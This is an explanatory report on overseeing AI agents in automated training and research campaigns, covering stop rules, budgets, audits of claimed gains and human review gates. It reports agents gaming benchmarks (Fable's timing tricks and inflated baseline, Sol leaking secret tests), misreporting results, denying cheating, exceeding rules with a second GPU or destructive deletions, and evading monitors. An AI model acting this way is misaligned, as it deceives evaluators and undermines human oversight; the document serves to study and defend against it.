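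### Writing a stop rule in advance

A stop rule states, before an experiment begins, what result will end it. For example, *Longer training on the best recipe* (2026), an entry in a public research log, describes a planned multi-day extension of a training run, to be stopped if the curve is flat over the first 10,000 to 15,000 steps. Writing the rule down in advance makes it harder to invent a reason to continue.

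Agents do invent such reasons. In one *ResearchGym* run, Claude Opus 4.5 spent about eight hours monitoring a training job that had crashed. It noticed that the log had stopped changing at 12:57 but decided the output was probably buffered. Foreman's launcher, which kills silent jobs, would have ended the wait much earlier.

Deciding when to leave a whole direction is harder, because good directions also produce failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* failures in a row is

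(1 − *p*)^*n*

Meta's early system accepted 10 of 64 changes to its main model, or 15.6%. At that rate, eight changes in a row would all fail 26% of the time, so the streak of eight failures was weak evidence that optimizer tuning was useless. The chance would drop below 5% only after 18 straight failures, or after nine at the later campaign's 29.6% acceptance rate.

The engineers still had good reason to step in after eight failures, because an untried direction can be a better choice even when the current one isn't hopeless. Suppose half of all directions never work and attempts in the other half succeed 15.6% of the time. After eight failures, the next attempt in the same direction has about a 3% chance of success, compared with 8% for an attempt in a new one.

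The company with the product manuals can use this reasoning to plan its 20 runs. The team has used three on the baseline and reserves two to repeat promising results, which leaves 15 for trying different directions, such as cleaning the training data, changing the training settings or turning the manuals into questions. Suppose half the possible directions can work, and each run in a direction that can work has a 30% chance of a real gain.

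| How the agent divides 15 runs | Chance of at least one real gain |
|---|---|
| 1 direction, 15 runs | 50% |
| 3 directions, 5 runs each | 80% |
| 5 directions, 3 runs each | 86% |
| 15 directions, 1 run each | 91% |

The last option looks best only because the calculation ignores two problems with switching. The first run in a new direction may fail because of a bug or a bad setting, and the agent may not have fifteen distinct ideas. A reasonable rule is to leave a direction after three failed runs in a row, which use 96 GPU-hours and cost about $335. A direction that can work will fail three times in a row 34% of the time, so the agent should mark the direction it leaves "on hold" and return to it if the others do no better.

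The rule also needs a definition of failure. If the test is too small, the agent may discard a good idea, as probably happened in the shadow evaluations. Suppose a change raises a model's true accuracy from 70% to 73%. On a 50-question test, the new model would have more than a one-in-three chance of scoring 70% or lower. On the company's 500 questions, the chance would be about 7%.

Lucky successes cause the opposite problem. By the earlier estimate, a useless change passes Meta's acceptance rule 21% of the time, so even in a direction where nothing works, nine attempts in a row would all fail only 12% of the time. If a pass counts only after an independent repeat confirms it, the chance of nine straight failures rises to about 66%. The company should therefore reset its count of failures only after a repeat confirms the pass.

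### Parallel candidates and fresh sessions

Testing several ideas at once reduces the time lost to one bad choice. Meta's later system tries about seven changes in each round, so a failed idea no longer delays the others. But seven variations of the same idea would still leave the agent stuck, so the harness should require ideas that take different approaches.

Letting the harness manage the jobs is also safer. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their GPT-5 agent a tool for running jobs in parallel, its average score fell from 39% of the published methods' scores to 13%. On one task, the agent started three jobs, assumed from their empty logs that they had failed, and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. These were single runs with an older model, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

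Parallel agents can also work separately and exchange results. Anthropic gives each of its automated alignment researchers its own sandbox and has them share findings and code. Sharing helps the agents avoid repeating each other's work, but it could also lead them all to pursue the same approach because it succeeded early.

*Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) combines parallel work with a fresh start. Separate runs of the same agent often levelled off at quite different scores, and extra compute didn't close the gap. The method therefore makes several copies of the agent at regular intervals. Each copy keeps the files but loses the conversation that produced them. After a fixed period, only the best-scoring copy continues, and the process repeats.

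Across 13 long tasks, this method scored 66.0% better than a single run and 44.4% better than taking the best of several independent runs, with the same total compute. Taking the best of several independent runs therefore improved on a single run by only about 15% (1.660 / 1.444 ≈ 1.15). These percentages come from scores rescaled for each task, so they don't translate directly into better accuracy or faster training. The method also needs a reliable score, because otherwise it could keep the luckiest copy instead of the best one.

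A fresh session on its own may change little. The TabPFN agent lost its context 14 times, but the harness sent it back to its project files each time, and it never restarted the research. Fork-and-flush also keeps the files, but its copies can diverge, and the harness then chooses between them. A team could also give one copy the code, data and results but not the old plan. That copy might repeat some failed work, so it should have a small budget.

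An agent can discard old reasoning and still keep what it has learned. MIT CSAIL's *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* (2026) describes Engram, which passes knowledge from each agent to the next. On a set of computer-system design problems, Engram did better than an earlier system that relied on one long-running agent.

### Budget reminders

The agents in the shadow evaluations could check their remaining time, model budget and GPU credit at any point, and often did, according to the logs. A timed message that only repeats those numbers would therefore probably change little, though the study did not test such reminders on their own.

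Prompting an agent to continue can solve early stopping. Kirgis and colleagues cite a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard that a person had to prompt GPT-5.5 each time it stopped before its time ran out. Sol's harness automatically prompted it to continue, but Sol still spent its money too soon and produced a weak paper.

A reminder is more likely to help if it requires a decision. When the Personas agent had used 5 of its 42 planned hours and had not tested two of its three methods, the harness could have reminded it of this and required it to test them or record a reason for dropping them. In Salesforce's campaign, a worker succeeded after the main agent began sending it new directions every half hour, though that was only one case.

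Separate spending caps for each stage would deal with overspending. A team with $3,000 might allow $1,000 for exploration, $1,500 for testing the best idea properly and $500 for writing. At $60 an hour, Sol would have reached the exploration cap after about 17 hours, with two-thirds of its money left. If no idea justified a larger test by then, a person could decide whether to release more money or end the project.

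## Checking that a reported improvement is real

At the end of the week, the company's agent reports that its best recipe answers 73.4% of the 500 test questions correctly, compared with an average of 70.3% for the old recipe. Someone has to check whether the model has really improved before anyone relies on that figure.

### Four kinds of false gain

A reported gain may be due to chance. The old recipe scored 69.0%, 70.2% and 71.8% in three runs. If that spread is typical, the luckiest of 15 useless changes would score about 2.4 points above the average. The gain may also come from leakage, in which test data gets into training, or from specification gaming, in which the agent exploits the scoring method. Even if the score is right, the write-up may be wrong, for example because it attributes the gain to a change that had no effect.

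| Cause | Sign in the scores | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The gain shrinks when the same code runs again | Many candidates, each run only once |
| Leakage | The model does much better on the old test than on new questions | The training program opened a test file, or training and test examples share text |
| Specification gaming | A clean copy of the scoring program gives a lower score | An edited scoring file, or work done outside the part that counts |
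| Misleading write-up | The scores are correct but don't support the claim | Numbers with no matching run, or failed runs left out |

An agent can also solve a test using information that it finds while working but would not have in the real setting. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination".

A mismatch between the reported score and a recomputed one is not enough to show that an agent cheated. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) recorded whether the scoring file had changed, which data files the training program opened, and whether the reported score matched the score from a clean copy of the scoring file. They also ran control agents that edited nothing, and the two scores still differed in 11 of the 240 control runs where the scoring file was unprotected. They therefore treated a mismatch as inconclusive unless they also found that the scoring file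 had been edited or that test data had been read.

### Fulcrum's CIFAR-10 speed test

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Programmers compete to train a network as quickly as possible to classify 94% of the test images correctly. In 2026 Fulcrum, which is building a benchmark of AI research skills, gave three models this task, to be done on a single A100 GPU. Each model had five attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt and no internet access. Claude Fable 5 started from the record-holding program, which takes 1.98 seconds.

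The harness measured an improvement of 22%. Fulcrum then audited the best attempt, removed the changes that didn't make training more efficient, and ran the remaining code 200 times. The average was 1.828 seconds, 7.6% faster than the record.

That 7.6% came from training on smaller images first. Fable shrank the images from 32×32 pixels to 24×24 for the first part of training, then used 28×28, and finished at full size. The smallest images have 56% as many pixels as the full-size ones, so the early steps take less time. The network needs slightly more steps to reach 94% accuracy, but the total time still falls. Engineers had already used this method on ImageNet, a larger image collection, but it was missing from the public CIFAR-10 record programs. Fable used some form of it in four of its five attempts.

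Fulcrum also timed the best attempt with some of the gaming left in:

| What the clock measured | Time | Gain over the record |
|---|---|---|
| All the work, on typical machines | 1.828 s | 7.6% |
| Only the work left after setup | 1.766 s | 10.7% |
| The same, on faster machines | 1.726 s | 12.7% |

The largest false gain in the table came from moving work outside the timed section. The program has to adjust the images and make randomly altered versions of them for training. The record program does this during the timed section, but Fable's program did it during setup, before the clock started. Anyone using Fable's program would still have to wait for that work to finish.

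Fable also looked for faster machines. Rented GPUs of the same type differ slightly in speed, and the harness averaged all timings of identical code, so a slow machine would normally count against a program. In one attempt, Fable avoided this by submitting slightly different copies of its program. The harness averaged each copy's timings separately, so Fable could keep the copy that had run on a fast machine.

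As a third trick, Fable made the program wait 60 seconds before the clock started, which let the GPU cool and recover from its power limit. This saved about 0.009 seconds, or half a percent.

These tricks don't add up to 22%. Fable reported a gain of 13.7% in its summary of the best attempt, so the 22% is probably an average over all five attempts. In another attempt, Fable used a second GPU, although the task was to train on one, and finished at 1.14 seconds.

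Some of the gaming began only after the harness prompted Fable to continue. In the best attempt, Fable declared its work complete with half its tokens unused. After the harness prompted it to keep improving its solution, it came up with the cooling pause. In other attempts, Fable began a roughly 60-round search for fast machines and switched to two GPUs right after similar prompts. A team that prompts its agent to continue should record when the agent first called its work finished, and check any later gains more strictly.

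Fable called only the changes to the training method and the GPU code "genuine", which suggests that it distinguished them from the gains that were not real. But it also presented the untimed image preparation as one of its main techniques, so a reviewer can't rely on its choice of words.

Fable's account of where the gains came from was worse. In one final report, it claimed that a better network and optimizer had cut the time from a 12-second baseline to 1.88 seconds. The program had started at about 2.17 seconds on the harness's clock, and the 12-second figure appears nowhere else in the log. Three of the improvements Fable listed were already in the program Fulcrum had given it. Fable's own changes to training accounted for almost none of the speedup in that attempt, and most of the rest came from finding a fast machine.

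The other two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could not beat the record. When Fulcrum started them from an older program, each improved its measured time by about 23%. Most of that gain came from shortening a training schedule that Fulcrum had padded so that the starting program would reliably reach 94%. Shortening the schedule is legitimate, but the padding makes the gain look more impressive than it is.

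### GPT-5.6 Sol's uncertain time horizon

A model that games its evaluation can make the measurement almost useless. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In some cases, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

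METR usually counts a run in which the agent cheated as a failure. This rule gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure can understate its ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for cheating. Discarding such runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

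A team can have the same problem when it compares two agents or two recipes. It should decide how to count cheated runs before it sees the results. If the choice of rule changes the conclusion, it should report the result under each one.

### How much current models differ

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores of several models near the top and bottom.

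| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences among the models that cheat least are uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may cheat about as rarely as GPT-6.2 Sol or about as often as Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between the models that cheat least and those that cheat most is far too large to be chance. Models from the same company also differ greatly, so a team should check the cheating rate again whenever it changes versions.

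Gray Swan counts more than raising a score as cheating, so its rates don't estimate how many reported training gains are false. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. Even when the rate is low, the chance of at least one case grows over a campaign. If an agent cheated in 4.1% of tasks, independently each time, that chance would be 57% over 20 tasks. At a rate of 0.8%, it would be 15%.

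Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute used a language model to search agents' logs for actions that broke the rules of its hacking tests. All five leading models had cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Forbidding cheating reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking tasks and found that stricter instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

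In the shadow evaluations of open-ended research, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the raw model calls and all the code that the agents had committed, and found no significant gaming. The agents dropped their initial, more appealing claims when the evidence went against them. In the Personas project, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. Seven of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick results.

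Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which helper agents invented or misrepresented results. The supervising agent, which had instructions to double-check the helpers' work, caught all five before the false results reached the final draft. There may be other cases that everyone missed.

These findings are compatible with the high cheating rates elsewhere, since an agent may report honestly on a research question and still manipulate the timing on a task scored by speed. The research agents had no numerical score to raise, and the people who would grade their papers knew the subject well. Kirgis and colleagues also defined gaming narrowly, as deceiving the reviewer with an attractive but unsupported result.

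### A checking procedure

A team can catch most false gains by applying six checks in order. The early checks are mostly automatic and make the later ones more informative, since investigating the cause of a gain is of little use if the gain disappears when the code runs again.

**1. The agent should not be able to edit the evaluator.** In tests by Atinafu and Cohen, two small language models edited the scoring program in about half of their runs without being told to. The study counted any change to the file, so some of those edits may have been innocent. Scoring with a protected copy stopped all of them from affecting the result. It also made the runs 25% to 31% longer, but these were short jobs, and the percentage increase should be smaller when training takes hours.

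Protecting the evaluator doesn't stop test data from leaking. In Atinafu and Cohen's scripted attacks, protecting either the scoring program or the test data left the other exposed, and only the two defences together stopped every attack. A locked evaluator can also have weaknesses. Fable's tricks worked by changing what the clock covered and which machine it ran on. Such weaknesses are worth fixing, since *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that simple hardening of the test environment removed 87.7% of exploits without reducing success on the tasks.

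**2. The company could score the final model on a held-out test.** It would write 500 new questions that played no part in the search and use them once. This catches both leaked answers and gradual adaptation to the old questions. It misses gaming that works on any question, such as padding answers when the grading program favours long ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) studied agents that could cheat on programming problems and found that held-out tests caught very little that a language-model judge had not already detected.

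**3. The old and new versions should both be rerun on fixed hardware.** They should use the same type of machine and the same timing rules, with several random seeds. Fulcrum could do 200 reruns because each took about two seconds. Three repeats of the company's new recipe would cost about $335. If the new runs are as noisy as the baseline, comparing three of them with the three old ones has a typical error of about 1.1 points. That is precise enough to confirm a gain of three points but not a gain of one. The original 73.4% should not count as one of the three new runs, because the agent picked it for being high. Reruns can reveal that a gain came from a lucky score or a faster machine, but they miss any error that recurs every time, such as leaked training data.

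**4. Remove one change at a time.** Engineers call this ablation. If the score stays the same without a change, the write-up should not credit that change. Running the company's recipe once without each of its four changes would cost about $450. For Meta's search-ranking model, one run without each of the 325 accepted changes would use roughly 83,000 GPU-hours, almost a quarter of the campaign's total. Removing changes in groups and testing only the largest claimed gains individually would take much less compute. Ablation can also mislead. If either of two changes is enough to produce the gain, removing just one makes it look useless.

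**5. A separate reviewer first checks the evidence without the agent's conversation.** As in Salesforce's campaign, the reviewer sees the goal, the code changes and the results. Gabor and colleagues found that a language-model judge was highly effective at recognising clear cases of gaming. Ambiguous cases are harder, and for these it helps if the reviewer can read the agent's reasoning after forming a first opinion. In 72% of the gaming episodes in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the agent explicitly stated a rationale for the exploit, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving.

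The team should choose the reviewer, because agents may give too much weight to a favourable one. In the shadow evaluations, one outside review tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports although the other reviewers were far more negative. AI reviewers also tended to list the most serious flaw among many minor ones, which made it easy to miss.

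Agents can copy a cheat even after it has been rejected. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. 94% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, and 34% did after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. A harness that keeps a list of failed ideas should therefore leave the working details of any exploit out of that list and store them where only people can read them.

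**6. Compare the write-up with the logs.** The write-up should link every number to a run, a code version and a saved score, and state how many runs failed. A program can check most of this and would have flagged Fable's 12-second baseline. Judging whether the ablations support the explanation takes a knowledgeable reader. This step won't catch a write-up that accurately reports the wrong measurement.

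### When the code works and the measurement is wrong

In *Lessons from using an AI coding agent in LLM systems research*, published in Computer Architecture Today, IBM researcher Vishakha Ramani describes using an agent to develop a router, a program that decides which GPUs handle each request to a language model. The agent wrote the routing rules and ran the experiments on a simulator. Its results were tidy and reproducible, but some were scientifically wrong.

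One experiment was meant to measure how many requests per second the system could sustain. The agent calculated that the system could keep up with 3.5 requests per second but not with 3.0. Ramani asked what the figure behind this result represented physically, and the agent found that it included the slow start of each run and the period at the end when no new requests arrived. The team replaced it with a count from the middle 80% of each run.

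In another case, a program that estimated waiting times had access to the length of the answer each request would produce, which a real router can't know in advance. The estimates passed the first checks, but the team became suspicious because they were identical to the estimates from a diagnostic version that was allowed to use future information. A held-out test would not have caught this, since the program would have received the answer length for every new request too.

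A third error came from adding two delays that happened at the same time. If moving a request's data takes 8 milliseconds and 6 milliseconds of queued work finishes during that time, the elapsed time is 8 milliseconds, but the program reported 14. More runs would have made the result more precise without correcting this error.

For each major result, the team now asks what physical event or resource the metric represents, what information the system had when it acted, whether the comparison was fair, and what would make them withdraw the claim. When someone asked such questions, the agent was good at answering them with traces and replays, but otherwise it usually accepted the definition in the task.

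The question about fairness led to a smaller final result. The team was comparing its router with fixed settings on the share of requests that met their time limits, but it had chosen those settings to maximise requests completed per second. When the team instead chose them to maximise the share that met their time limits, the settings' score rose from 0.9198 to 0.9296. The router scored 0.9327, so its lead fell from 0.0129 to 0.0031. It still beat the better settings in 11 of 18 conditions, tied in three and lost in four, so the team claimed only that the router worked reliably across conditions without advance tuning.

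## Where a person still has to decide

Ramani's team caught its errors because someone asked what a number meant. Nobody can question every step of a week-long campaign, so a team has to choose in advance which decisions people will make.

### Six decisions in a campaign

Three campaigns from earlier sections show how companies divide these decisions. In the table, "Meta ads" refers to Meta's Ranking Engineer Agent and "Meta search" to Meta's search-ranking campaign. The last column also draws on other projects, because a campaign with a working check can't show what happens without one.

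| Decision | Who decides in practice | What that person needs to see | When the check was missing or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Engineers (Meta search) | Whether past gains in the score carried over to users | Click gains did not reliably carry over, and engineers had to replace the objective |
| Access and budget | Engineers, using a checklist (Meta ads) | The list of permissions, the estimated GPU cost and the cap | GPT-5.6 Sol, with no cap on each stage, spent $3,000 in just over two days |
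| Plan | An engineer, before any job runs (Meta ads) | The ideas to test, their order and the stop rules | The Personas agent dropped two of its three methods after 5 hours |
| Change of direction | An engineer at any time (Meta search), or the person at the daily check-in (Salesforce) | Failures grouped by kind of idea | The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours and never started over |
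| Acceptance of the final model | An engineer, who reviews all the accumulated changes (Meta search) | Repeat runs, ablations and a logged run behind each number | A harness measured a 22% speedup where Fulcrum's audit found 7.6% |
| Release | Engineers, after a live test (Meta search), or company leaders, on a safety group's advice (OpenAI) | Effects that the objective leaves out | No example in these campaigns; Meta's live test caught a slowdown that the objective ignored |

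Meta's advertising agent gets most of its approvals before it starts. Engineers grant access through a preflight checklist, and the agent may work only on the code for ad-ranking models. It then proposes a plan, estimates the total GPU cost and confirms both with an engineer. A typical plan tests ideas separately, combines the promising ones, and spends the rest of the approved budget on the best candidates. Meta reports that runs pause or halt when they reach a budget threshold, and that people give the final approvals.

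In the search-ranking work, engineers mostly intervened while the agent was running. *MLE Agents* describes four kinds of intervention, with examples from both versions of the system. Engineers suggested ideas when progress stalled, listed failed directions for the agent to avoid, changed the objective, and tightened the limits on training. For example, they cut the warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises, from 300,000 steps to 200,000 so that the models would stay practical to deploy.

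None of these interventions paused the loop. Each took effect in the next iteration, and the loop ran 131 iterations in 31 days, or about one every six hours. Seven candidates trained under an outdated instruction would use roughly 1,800 GPU-hours, or $6,300 at *Athanor*'s price. Stopping the loop for nine hours overnight to wait for an answer would have left the 512 GPUs that one iteration uses idle, at a cost of about $16,000 if Meta had reserved them. Letting the agent continue is the better choice when a late correction only wastes some compute, but it would be a poor choice if the next iteration could delete shared data.

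At Salesforce, a person checked in on the agent once a day for ten days. Nijkamp and colleagues count 25 escalations, in which the agent passed a question up to that person, and 9 decisions that only the person could make. The agent escalated about once for every eight times it woke. Most problems never reached the person, because the harness sent them first to the main agent and then to a stronger model. Only decisions on a set list went to the person. A question that arises at a random time waits 12 hours on average for a daily check-in, so this arrangement works only if the agent has something else to do while it waits.

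### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and release

A company that builds frontier models has more to decide at the end of a campaign. In November 2026, OpenAI published a document describing three stages for a model: research in isolated environments, use by its own staff, and release to the public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards.

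OpenAI treats letting its staff use a model as a large change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Before allowing this, the company tests whether the model tries to get around safety restrictions and replays records of past coding work to see how the model would behave. Before public release, it runs more tests, reviews warnings from the period of staff use, and has outsiders test its most capable models.

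The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advising from deciding. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A small company doesn't need three bodies, but it can still have one person check the evidence and another decide whether to release the model.

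Some decisions are too urgent to wait for a person. In the September incident that led OpenAI to pause training, monitors detected within 15 minutes that a research model had reached the internet. Staff began checking three minutes later and stopped the work two and a half hours after that, 日本時事新聞 reports. An agent working at the rate of those in *RSI Arena* would make about 75 tool calls in that time. OpenAI's system now pauses such work automatically, and people decide whether to resume it.

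### Approving every action

Having a person approve each command is the most cautious arrangement, but it leads to approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people were careless.

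In a more convincing, controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a classifier rather than a person judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

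A person added very little as a second check. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught 6 of them. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had little to lose in a practice environment, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. An engineer whose own checkpoints are at risk would presumably read more carefully. But a long campaign has far more than 50 prompts. An average agent in *RSI Arena* made 4,400 tool calls, and approving them at ten seconds each would take about 12 hours, spread across day and night.

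Data from real use also support using the classifier, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

People seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge. The same users who rejected 3% of permission prompts rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. This suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't show that they judge them well, because a user may reject a sound plan after a change of mind. The difference favors asking people about a campaign's plan and leaving routine commands to an automatic check.

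### Reviewing at gates or staying on the loop

Users tend to move away from step-by-step approval on their own as they gain experience with coding agents. In early 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models. According to a summary on the wiki jc-aiwiki, new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

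Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says these users let the agent work but step in when something looks unusual. A more mechanical explanation is that someone who approves each step can stop the agent by saying no, while someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt. Either way, these users were watching sessions that rarely lasted an hour, and relying on someone to watch and step in won't work when the agent runs overnight.

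For a campaign, the choice mainly determines how much can go wrong before someone checks. The table shows three arrangements for the company with the product manuals, whose agent has eight GPUs and a cap of 800 GPU-hours for the week.

| Arrangement | Human decisions in a week | Compute a mistake can waste before the next review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Possibly thousands | Almost none, if the person notices | People stop reading, and jobs wait overnight |
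| Review at gates | About six | Up to the full cap, about $2,800 | Nobody sees the agent drift between gates |
| Human on the loop, checking daily | About seven | 192 GPU-hours, about $670 | The agent may do something irreversible before the next check |

The last two arrangements cover each other's weaknesses, so the company should combine them. An engineer approves the objective, access, budget and plan on Monday, reads the project page each morning, and decides at the end whether to accept the model. Between these checks, a classifier or a withheld permission has to stop dangerous commands, because a daily check would come too late.

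Anthropic reports that during a long session on its own cluster, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

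### When output outruns review

Gates also fail when too much work reaches them. Meta's advertising agent let three engineers prepare improvements for eight models, work that had previously required two engineers per model. Early users produced five proposals in the time one had taken. Unless Meta's reviewers also became faster, they had about a fifth as much time for each proposal.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had called for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. The company did not reach the target until the tenth month. By then, the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5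 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before. People's capacity for careful review barely changed, and the additional changes received automatic review or approval without comment.

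The code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss slow damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. The measures are even less reassuring for machine learning, where faults are easier to miss.

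Open-source AI research shows a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter on GitHub. Pull requests with traces of AI authorship were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it comes mainly from a few prolific people. Review was rarest for contributors classed as fleet operators, whose review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

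Engineers disagree about the human role in code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the bottleneck limiting the gains from AI, and another that wants people accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM takes the first view to its extreme and forbids people from reviewing code.

Both camps are partly right about training campaigns. Reading all 325 changes that Meta's harness accepted would take weeks and might not reveal which ones helped. But someone still has to know what the final model does and why it is better. A team can leave time for that by limiting how many results reach a reviewer. The company's agent might produce 20 runs in a week but submit only one recipe for acceptance, with the evidence required in the table of decisions.

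Measuring whether reviewers catch errors is also useful. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a development process needs and how much it gets. The paper proposes tracking the share of AI-written work that is defective, grouped by how closely people had reviewed it. If closely reviewed work is defective as often as the rest, the review is probably accomplishing little. A small team won't have enough cases for this comparison, but it can plant a known error in a report, such as a test question in the training data, and see whether the reviewer finds it.

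### Can AI reviewers take over?

Automatic review is already common, and the evidence favours it for dangerous commands. Accepting a research result or choosing a direction takes a different kind of judgment, and the evidence on automating it depends heavily on whether the work has a reliable score.

The best case for AI judgment comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and flattery. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and testing them on several benchmarks. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours for each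 idea.

After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours. The agents did just as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a researcher's idea, so expert guidance at the start had no measurable benefit in this setting. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher.

The contest was uneven, though. The agents could test a method, read the score and try again, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw a result. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, which inflates it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore see the result as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. In that division, people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

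The search was useful because people chose several different benchmarks. When the agents optimised for only one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The agents also needed oversight. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read each method's code before it could run, and monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid their use of benchmark data from the reviewing model.

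AI judgment looks much weaker when there is no score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced person would agree on 77%. Random guessing would average 50%, and would do at least as well as Fable on 92 pairs about 4% of the time. Because Fable was also the best of several models, its lead over guessing is weak evidence of any skill.

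TASTE measures how well a model's judgments agree with those of researchers. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments made with strong confidence. Even so, a model that disagreed with them might have picked the proposal that would have worked better. But for now, a team that replaced its expert with a model would get different decisions and have no evidence that they were better.

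More AI reviewers would help only if they made different mistakes. If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors, 4% get past both when their misses are independent, but 20% do when they miss the same errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this danger is greatest in research that is hard to judge, where a convincing result may contain a systematic error that both people and agents miss. Everyone would then be confident in a false conclusion, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone. People can also miss the same error without AI. Ramani's team found one of its errors only because two sets of estimates were suspiciously identical.

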